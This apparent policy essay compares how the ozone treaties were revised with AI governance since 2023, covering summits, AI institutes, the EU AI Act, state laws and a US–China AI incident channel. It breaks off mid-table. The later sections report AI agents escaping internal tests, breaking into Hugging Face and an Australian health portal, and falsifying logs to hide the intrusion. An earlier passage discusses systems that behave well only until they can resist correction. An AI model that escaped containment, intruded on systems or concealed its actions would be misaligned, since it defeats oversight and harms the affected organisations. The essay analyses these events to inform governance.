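Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 chemists suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy this ozone. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up a negotiating group in 1981, and a first specific proposal to control CFCs followed in 1983, according to *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a history of the treaties. Governments could not agree on controls, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed them only to cooperate on research, exchange information and work on later protocols.

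Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". Talks on binding limits began in December 1986 and took nine months. The draft that UNEP (1987) prepared for the final conference in Montreal still had the definition of a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. Delegates finished the protocol on 16 September 1987, before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the hole.

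Ratification was also quick. The protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven parties, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. Thirty had done so by then, including the European Economic Community, and 14 of those ratified between 16 and 30 December, according to the list in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

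The protocol limits a weighted total for each group of chemicals:

L = Σ mᵢ × dᵢ

Here mᵢ is a country's consumption of a chemical in tonnes (production plus imports minus exports), and dᵢ is the damage a tonne does to ozone compared with a tonne of CFC-11. The value of dᵢ is 1 for CFC-12 and 0.8 for CFC-113. A country that used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 500 of CFC-113 in 1986 would start with a weighted total of 1,400. To halve that, it could give up CFC-113 entirely and cut CFC-12 by 300 tonnes. Governments could therefore start with the uses that were cheapest to replace.

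Members tightened the limits in London in June 1990 and again in Copenhagen in November 1992. The American Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reprints the London decisions, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen* (1992) contains the Copenhagen ones. The table shows how much of the five main CFCs an industrialised country could use, as a percentage of its 1986 use.

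| Period | Montreal 1987 | London 1990 | Copenhagen 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 80 from July | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 50 from July | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The London revision dropped the small cut due in 1993 but set an end date for CFC use. Over the eight years in the table, the original text would have let a country use about 5.75 times the amount it used in 1986. The London revision reduced that to about 3.5 times and the Copenhagen revision to 1.5, apart from exemptions for essential uses. For halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, the 1987 text required only a freeze. The London revision required their use to end from 2000, and the Copenhagen revision moved that date to 1994.

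The first two versions of the Montreal Protocol would have failed even if every member had obeyed them. *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*, an official explainer hosted by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, gives projections of the chlorine and bromine available to destroy ozone. Under the 1987 and London limits, the total would have kept rising, though more slowly than without the protocol. The Copenhagen limits were the first projected to reduce it. With no protocol and emissions growing 3 per cent a year, the total would have reached almost ten times its 1980 value by the mid-2050s.

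### How an adjustment works

The 1987 text requires members to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. At least a year before each review, they must convene panels of experts on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the costs, and the panels have a year to report. The secretariat must send out any proposed adjustment six months before the meeting that will decide on it.

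Members first try to agree on adjustments by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt one. Originally this majority also had to account for at least half of the members' consumption, so the biggest users had a good chance of blocking a change if they acted together. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) records that the London meeting replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities of developing countries and of the other members. In practice, members have adopted adjustments by consensus, but a government that holds out knows the others could outvote it. In the weapons talks in Geneva, a single objection can block a decision.

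The decision binds all member governments, including any that opposed it, six months after the UN notifies them. A government that can't accept the result may withdraw, but only after four years of membership and with a year's notice.

Adjustments can change only the amounts, dates and weights for chemicals already on the list. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it. In Copenhagen, members adopted both kinds of change on the same day. The adjustments bound all members ten months later, while the amendment took almost 19 months to enter into force, in June 1994. The London adjustments had taken eight months and the London amendment 25. By July 1993 only 65 parties had ratified the London amendment.

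The gap can last much longer. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs and turned out to be strong greenhouse gases. Ten years later, 22 of the 198 parties had not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*.

The drafters also chose a useful default, under which the 50 per cent cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the members, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. A government that wanted weaker limits had to win that majority, whereas under Finke's proposed cap on AI training it would only have to refuse every extension.

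Legislatures accepted this because they gave up only a narrow power. They had approved the list of chemicals, the method of calculation and the voting rule, and they left it to later meetings to decide how much to cut and how soon. Tacit acceptance, which shipping treaties use, works on a similar principle.

### Why a weak start could become strong

The trade rules made it costly to stay out. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members, and they were later to ban imports of products containing CFCs from them as well. From 1993, a member that exported CFCs to non-members could no longer subtract those exports from its own consumption, so each tonne it sold to them would count against its own allowance. A non-member could avoid the import bans by proving that it met the same limits, but then it gained little by not joining. In 2009 the protocol became the first environmental treaty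 with universal ratification.

Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, as long as they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. In London members also created a fund to pay these countries' costs of switching to alternatives. In November 2026 members agreed on a budget of $695 million for the fund for the next three years, of which $360 million is new money.

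Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making them. A company that has invested in a replacement gains when governments ban the original sooner, so some of the treaty's likely opponents came to benefit from stricter limits. The early replacements, hydrochlorofluorocarbons, do 88 to 98 per cent less damage to ozone than CFC-11 but still do some, and in 2007 members moved the end date for them about a decade earlier.

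Finally, the damage was slow because CFCs accumulate in the atmosphere over decades. Allowing too much for five years therefore delayed recovery without making it impossible. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), the World Meteorological Organization expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. There was time to correct the treaty, but the correction came too late for people who developed skin cancer in the meantime.

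An AI agreement would have some of the same advantages. Few companies build the strongest models and few factories make the chips they use, so members could refuse to sell chips to outsiders. This would work only if members controlled most of the supply, so China would probably have to eventually join or be unable to make enough chips of its own.

Substitutes are harder to find for AI than for CFCs. Nobody wanted CFCs for their effect on ozone, so another gas could replace them. The general ability that makes an AI system useful is also much of what makes it dangerous. Narrow systems, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, could replace some uses of general ones, but they could not give a company or an army the broad advantage it is racing for.

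### The case for starting small

In 1987 no conference could have agreed on the limits adopted in 1992, because governments lacked the evidence, the replacement chemicals and the experience of working together. The weak protocol they signed helped to supply all three. It required countries to report their figures every year, gave expert panels a regular audience, and gave chemical companies reason to expect that replacements would sell. If delegates had insisted on a complete ban in 1987, they might have reached no agreement at all.

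People who favour the same approach for AI can also argue that nobody yet knows enough to write the right rules. Even Scher and Thiergart thought their focus on training runs might have to widen later. A first agreement that required companies to report large training runs and incidents would at least give the next round of negotiators some data, and the people running it would gain experience.

The Montreal Protocol contains a mistake that its experts did not foresee. Members exempted CFCs and related chemicals used as raw material for other products, on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that this assumption no longer holds. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that they put the figure at about 3.6 per cent, and that use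 of these raw materials grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, although experts had expected it to fall. At current rates, the ozone layer would take about seven years longer to recover. Specialists in a well-measured branch of chemistry were wrong by a factor of about seven, so a first AI treaty will almost certainly contain mistakes too, and plans should not depend on its having none.

### The case for getting it right the first time

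The opposing argument is that members could revise the ozone treaty only because their early mistakes left them able to. Some AI failures would not leave people able to correct an agreement. One is loss of control, in which a system acts against the people who run it and they can no longer shut it down or retrain it. Another is one party gaining a permanent, decisive advantage, because that party would not have to accept new rules. This reasoning is behind the proposal to prevent superintelligence by treaty.

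Loss of control poses a further difficulty. A weak system that would resist correction if it could may behave well only because resisting would fail. Engineers can practise on such systems for years, but the first full test of their methods comes with the first system strong enough to resist successfully, and if the methods fail, there may be no second test. Rules that governments had adjusted to the behaviour of weaker systems would also not have been fully tested until then.

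A weak agreement can also reduce the will to make a strong one, because politicians can point to it and move on. The Montreal Protocol avoided this partly because scientists kept reporting alarming new measurements. Many treaties started small, and this one is the famous success. Governments also began on climate change with a framework convention, in 1992, and emissions have kept rising.

The two sides disagree about whether a weak first agreement speeds up an adequate one or delays it, and a rough calculation shows that this matters more than the yearly risk to the choice between signing now and holding out. Suppose that each year without adequate rules carries a 5 per cent chance of an irreversible failure. If governments sign a weak agreement now and make it adequate in five years, as the ozone negotiators did, the chance of avoiding such a failure until then is 77 per cent. If they hold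 out for an adequate treaty and get it in eight years, the chance is 66 per cent. If the weak agreement satisfies everyone and the adequate one takes 20 years, the chance is 36 per cent.

### When correction works

Members can correct a treaty only if they notice its errors. For ozone, they could compare the figures that governments reported with independent measurements of the air. These measurements revealed emissions of CFC-11 that no government had reported. They now also differ from the reported figures for HFC-23, a by-product of chemical factories, according to KT Press's *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Even so, the error about raw materials went uncorrected for decades.

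Interpreting measurements of the ozone hole requires long records. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, though the 2025 hole was among the smallest since 1992. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers attribute much of the 2026 hole's size to unusual winds and estimate that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 level. They could separate the effects of weather from those of chemistry because they had 48 years of observations.

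AI has nothing like air sampling, and a company may not notice every failure of its own systems. Public misuse, such as fraud, is much easier to see, so rules on it are better suited to trial and error.

The harm must also be reversible, or at least slow. Many problems with AI meet this condition, including unfair decisions, poor security and most accidents, but the two failures above do not. A weapon made with AI's help might or might not meet it.

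Members also need time between rounds. The London and Copenhagen meetings were 29 months apart, and AI task horizons would double about seven times in that period if they doubled every four months. A full cycle, from scientific assessment to binding adjustment, takes over three years, or more than nine doublings at that rate. Work on the current assessment began in 2024, and NOAA lists its delivery for the end of December 2026. A proposal then needs six months' notice, and an adjustment has usually taken another eight to ten months to become binding.

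If AI wrote the assessment in a day, the cycle would fall to about 14 months, or three and a half doublings. Most of the remaining time would be notice periods, which governments could shorten. They set these periods partly to give factories time to change their equipment. A company can stop a training run in an afternoon, so an AI agreement could use notice periods of a few weeks. A vote that binds everyone would also remove most of the wait for legislatures.

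Shorter cycles would still not help with a failure that ends the process. The ozone negotiators began with loose limits and tightened them. To guard against such a failure, governments could do the reverse for the most capable AI systems, setting the first limit stricter than they think necessary and relaxing it as evidence comes in, since the next meeting can fix a limit that is too strict. Fewer governments would sign, and patients might wait longer for medicines that a stronger system could have helped to find. But the same agreement could combine a strict limit on a few dangerous activities with light rules on everything else, and members could learn from the light rules by trial and error.

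### Dates by stage

| Stage | Vienna Convention | Montreal Protocol | London and Copenhagen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Negotiating group set up 1981; first draft 1982 | Scientific assessment 1985; workshops 1986 | Expert panels reported 1989 and 1991 |
| Bargaining | 1982 to March 1985 | December 1986 to 16 September 1987 | Final meetings 27–29 June 1990 and 23–25 November 1992 |
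| Approval | Adopted 22 March 1985; in force 22 September 1988 | In force 1 January 1989 | Adjustments in force 7 March 1991 and 22 September 1993; amendments 10 August 1992 and 14 June 1994 |
| Build-up | UNEP provided the secretariat | First meeting of members 1989; procedure for violations written later | Fund for developing countries, agreed 1990 |
| Revision | Protocol added 1987 | Five amendments between 1990 and 2016, plus repeated adjustments | End date for early CFC replacements moved up in 2007 |

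## AI institutes, summits and laws since 2023

Slightly more than 33 months have passed since governments held the first AI summit in November 2023. Members of the Montreal Protocol first tightened the ozone treaty's limits 33 months after adopting it. Governments have taken months to set up bodies that study and test AI. Binding rules have mostly taken years, and governments softened or postponed several of them before they applied.

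### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI summit took place at Bletchley Park in Britain. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration was not binding, but the meeting led to a scientific report on AI risks, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first version of the report appeared six months later.

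In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised to publish limits on the risks they would accept. They also promised not to develop or release any model they couldn't keep within those limits. Each company chose its own limits, and no government could enforce them.

France hosted the next summit in February 2025 and widened the agenda to jobs and investment. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that Britain lost control of the summit series once other governments began to care about AI and brought their own priorities. At the New Delhi summit a year later, India put access to AI and its benefits first, and the United States signed a declaration that promised only voluntary cooperation.

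### Institutes that test by invitation

Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute seven months later. The United States announced its own institute the same week. Both test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU linked their institutes in a network.

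Neither the American nor the British AI institute can require companies to give it access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute early access, but either could have refused. Britain committed £100 million to its institute over two years. According to Chatham House, the major AI companies spend more than that in a week.

A minister can quickly redirect an institute that has no law behind it, or end its work. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security instead of bias and free speech. In June the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Leicht writes that the US government had already come close to closing it by accident. The network dropped "safety" from its name that December. Testing continued under the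 new names, so the renaming did less damage than it might seem.

### The UN panel and dialogue

In September 2024 UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue, a regular meeting where governments would discuss how to govern AI. In August 2025 they passed a resolution that set up both and scheduled the first dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

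The UN took 17 months to appoint a panel that can only advise. Bengio's team did a similar job in six months because Britain picked the chair, paid for the staff and didn't need a vote. The slower UN process may give its panel more authority with countries that had little say in the British project. Chatham House doubts that the UN has the speed or technical capacity to keep up with AI, and expects the UN's habit of deciding by consensus to weaken whatever governments agree.

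### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, began work on an AI treaty in 2022 and adopted it in May 2024. The EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, took part, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Parties to the treaty must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

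The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence had 21 signatories and one ratification by late October 2026, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The EU ratified it in May 2026, 20 months after signing. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately because it joined on their behalf. The three will therefore have to come from the Council of Europe's other 19 members.

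Signing usually starts a long legal review. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister said the next steps were to study what ratification would require and then to align national law, according to the news site Meta.mk. AI could help with that study, since much of it is comparing one legal text with many others.

The treaty will be mild even once it applies, with governments reporting to one another and no inspectors or fines. Each government also decides whether to apply the treaty's principles to private companies or to deal with companies by other means. Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other means. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through its existing AI Act.

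### An EU law overtaken by its subject

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, banning a few uses, such as social scoring, and setting duties for high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later. The model behind it had no single use, so it didn't fit the categories, and the European Parliament and the member governments had to add a chapter on general-purpose models while still negotiating the rest.

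This nearly sank the law. Leicht writes that negotiators reached their early compromises when AI was a technical matter of consumer protection. Once AI became important to the economy and to voters, ministers and heads of government took over, and they had little reason to trust deals their officials had struck with other priorities in mind. Chatham House adds that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the rules for these models. The parties reached a deal in December 2023.

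Under the new chapter, every provider must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, chemical or biological incidents and loss of control. A model normally counts as one of the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can change that threshold itself, and the change takes effect unless the Parliament or the governments object within a few months. This works much like an adjustment to the ozone treaty.

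The Commission gained the power to enforce the chapter on 2 August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. Bargaining had taken about 32 of those months and formal approval almost eight. The remaining 24 were a waiting period that lawmakers wrote into the Act. If AI had eliminated the bargaining, the process would have taken about half as long, but the real saving would be smaller because negotiators spent some of the 32 months deciding what to do about a technology that changed during the talks. Between the agreement on the chapter and the start of enforcement, the length of task that the best models could manage on METR's measure rose from a few minutes to twelve hours or more.

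### Duties postponed before they applied

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They cover AI used in hiring, education, credit, policing and infrastructure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them through a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Most of these duties now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices start in August 2028.

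One official reason was that technical standards were missing. A company that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the law, so without these standards it is unclear exactly what compliance requires. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service has kept up to date, records that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request.

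AI could probably have saved months, though not all 41, by helping to write the standards, which are long technical texts. But committees of experts from companies and national bodies have to agree on them, and how accurate a hiring tool must be is partly a political decision. Governments had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes more cosmetic than real, because they mainly provided more time. The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a broad pause. The Omnibus kept the rules for general-purpose models, widened the powers of the Commission's AI Office, which enforces those rules, and added a new ban.

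The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 for the Act itself. Delaying obligations is much easier than writing them, and the approaching deadline forced legislators to decide. The EU can evidently legislate quickly, but so far it has done so mostly to give companies more time to comply.

### Strong powers and 36 people

The EU's AI Office has the strongest formal powers of any AI regulator outside China. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said in September that it could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

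The EU unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff when enforcement of the AI Act began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The American missile inspectorate started with about as many, but it could borrow trained officers. Dagens PS' *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites an estimate that supervising the most powerful models would take more than 150 people, and reports that hiring is slow because EU salaries can't compete with those at AI companies.

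In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed break-ins by its own models during tests. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and on 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the European Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies themselves don't always know what their agents are doing.

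It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act was written to regulate products, but the most alarming failures so far have happened in the laboratory. It generally exempts testing before a model goes on sale, and some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who disagrees, saying the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

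As of October the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. But the day after the Commission's powers took effect, 고 reported in *EU, AI 규제 칼 빼들었다…오픈AI·구글도 출시 전 심사받는다* that Anthropic had agreed to give the EU access to its Mythos model after months of requests. The timing suggests but doesn't prove that the powers influenced Anthropic's decision.

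The EU could face US retaliation if it fully uses its new powers to enforce the AI Act. After the European Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

### What companies promise, and take back

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

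That argument has some force, and critics valued the original pledge for the same reason, since a promise to pause only when pausing has no downside adds little. The episode suggests that a single company's limits will not hold when its rivals have none, which is a reason to want an agreement that covers them all.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a non-binding agreement between President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest. The companies also agreed to make sure their models don't hack into other systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the two-page text creates no new regulatory requirements,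 though it allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. The accord has no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

The accord came quickly, less than three months after the Hugging Face break-in. Seven companies had made similar voluntary promises to President Biden in July 2023, including outside testing of their models. The accord goes further on auditing and board oversight, but a company can still leave without penalty.

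In October 2023, Biden imposed one binding duty by executive order, requiring companies to report their largest training runs to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later, as he had withdrawn from the Iran deal in his first term.

### State laws and other quick rules that bind

California's experience shows that a state can act quickly on AI but may have to settle for weaker rules. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models and made them liable in court for unsafe ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A milder bill, introduced in January 2025, became law in September and took effect in January 2026. Large developers must now publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives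 are in immediate danger. Violations can bring fines of up to $1 million each.

New York followed the same course. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after legislators agreed to cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million and drop a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The law takes effect in January 2027. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and, like the EU, postponed it before it applied. The Trump administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI.

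California is a partial exception to the pattern. Its bill became binding law in a year, but the law mainly requires companies to disclose what they do.

China is a clearer exception. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final rules took effect that August. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm, and the regulator can suspend the service. The regulator led the drafting and enforces the rules, and it didn't need a legislative vote. However, the final rules were milder than the draft and exempted systems that the public can't use.

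The EU has one quick success too. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating X over its chatbot Grok, after manipulated sexual images spread on the platform. Lawmakers used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that generate such images without consent, and the ban has applied since 2 December. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the limit for general-purpose models. The ban had advantages similar to those of the Chernobyl warning treaty: the harm was obvious, few companies would defend the product, and a suitable law was already before the Parliament.

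| Body or rule | From proposal to operation | Can it bind? | Can it inspect? | Can it sanction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific report on AI risks | 6 months | No | No | No |
| UK institute | 7 months | No | If the company agrees | No |
| UN panel | 17 months | No | No | No |
| White House accord | In effect once signed | No | Through auditors the companies hire | No |
| China's rules for generative AI | 4 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
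| EU ban on non-consensual sexual images | Under a year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's law | 12 months | Yes, mainly to disclose | No | Yes, small fines |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 63 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | 79 months, if the new date holds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe treaty | Over four years so far | Once in force | No | No |

The pattern mostly holds for rules that need several governments or that would restrict powerful companies. But an existing authority can impose a binding rule within a year if the demand is narrow. An advisory body can also be slow, as the UN panel was, if nearly 200 governments have to agree on its members.

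### Failure or an early phase?

Leicht thinks that governance designed before a crisis will almost always fail, because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. He expects talks that begin with deepfakes and copyright to collapse when leaders start to worry about weapons. Like Chatham House, he wants draft texts ready for an emergency. But he expects only narrow deals, so he thinks the texts should be short and separable enough for leaders to adopt quickly.

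His main example, the AI Act, supports his argument less than he suggests. The Act survived the change of priorities, and its most relevant chapter exists only because of that change. The delay made the law better suited to current AI than the Commission's original proposal would have been.

The older cases are a reason for patience, since binding rules on reactor safety came eight years after Chernobyl. AI governance looks quick by comparison, having gone from a first summit to a regulator with power to fine the leading companies in under three years.

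Building institutions at a normal pace may still be too slow for AI. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would double 24 times in eight years. The rules now in force cover only part of the danger, and no international body can inspect an AI laboratory.

The first real evidence will be how regulators respond to the break-ins of 2026. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Tech Policy Press that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. If the Commission has only sent letters by February 2027, when the six months end, companies will have less reason to fear its stronger powers.

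### Dates by stage

| Stage | Council of Europe treaty | UN panel and dialogue | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Feasibility study, December 2020 | Expert advisory body, 2023–2024 | Policy paper, February 2020; proposal, April 2021 |
| Bargaining | 2022 to early 2024 | September 2024 to August 2025 | April 2021 to December 2023 |
| Approval | Adopted May 2024; one of five ratifications by October 2026 | Resolution, August 2025 | Published July 2024; in force August 2024 |
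| Build-up | None yet | Panel appointed February 2026; first dialogue set for July 2026 | AI Office from 2024; power to fine model providers from August 2026 |
| Revision | None | None | Omnibus, proposed November 2025, in force July 2026 |

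## The US–China channel for AI incidents

None of the bodies that governments have set up since 2023 gives the United States and China a quick way to warn each other when an AI system does something dangerous. On 25 September 2026 the two countries agreed to create such a channel, 28 months after their first official AI talks and five days after American officials formally proposed it. By early December neither government had said what would count as an incident or who would answer a warning.

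### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold AI talks when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Biden told Xi that they had to understand each other without misconceptions, according to Lawfare. Officials met in Geneva the following May. Four participants said that the American delegation arrived with high hopes but that the Chinese side dismissed its worries about runaway AI as academic, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Chinese delegation also complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

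In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Few people would dispute this, and the statement had no means of checking compliance, yet it came a year after their summit in Woodside. Chinese officials often suspect that American proposals to reduce risk are meant to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, argued in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that direct talks between governments could not wait, even if they were modest at first.

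### The incidents of summer 2026

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments agreed to resume talks on AI, according to China's foreign ministry (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The agreement came before that summer's incidents, which gave the talks a concrete subject. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide the break-in. VOA, the American state broadcaster, reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

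Neither break-in involved China. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He wrote that it was unclear how one government would assure the other that the break-in was not deliberate.

The American position did not seem friendly to such an arrangement. On 9 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Eleven days later, he proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. He described this as a way to communicate and nothing like a treaty (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The American trade representative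 said the talks excluded export controls on chips, the subject China most wanted to reopen.

### Two governments' accounts

The presidents announced the agreement at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. It is the seventh outcome listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Under the Chinese text, the two countries will hold an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents.

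The White House published nearly the same terms but called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and said both sides had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The positions of 2024 had partly reversed. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must stay under human control.

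In China's summary of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A day later the United States had still not published its own summary, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. No written statement from the meeting contains this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent said in one version that people must be involved in "any military decisions" and in another that AI must not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone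 that steers itself to a target over the last few hundred metres might break the first rule but not the second.

### What counts as an incident

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that either government could use the channel to alert the other to a serious incident involving its models, but he didn't say how serious it would have to be (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). Specialists who spoke to VOA differed on what would qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an autonomous agent getting unauthorised access to internet resources in either country as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson included both accidents in AI research and deliberate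 attacks that use AI.

On 4 December, The New York Times reported that hackers linked to China had used an AI tool to break into several American agencies, including the FBI and the CIA. China denied it, and the Trump administration played down the intrusions as routine spying, according to El Español's *EEUU investiga si hackers vinculados a China piratearon* (2026). The table applies the three specialists' brief remarks to this case and the two earlier ones. Its answers are inferences, because none of the specialists has judged these cases.

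| Possible trigger | Hugging Face, July | Australian health portal | US agencies, reported December |
|---|---|---|---|
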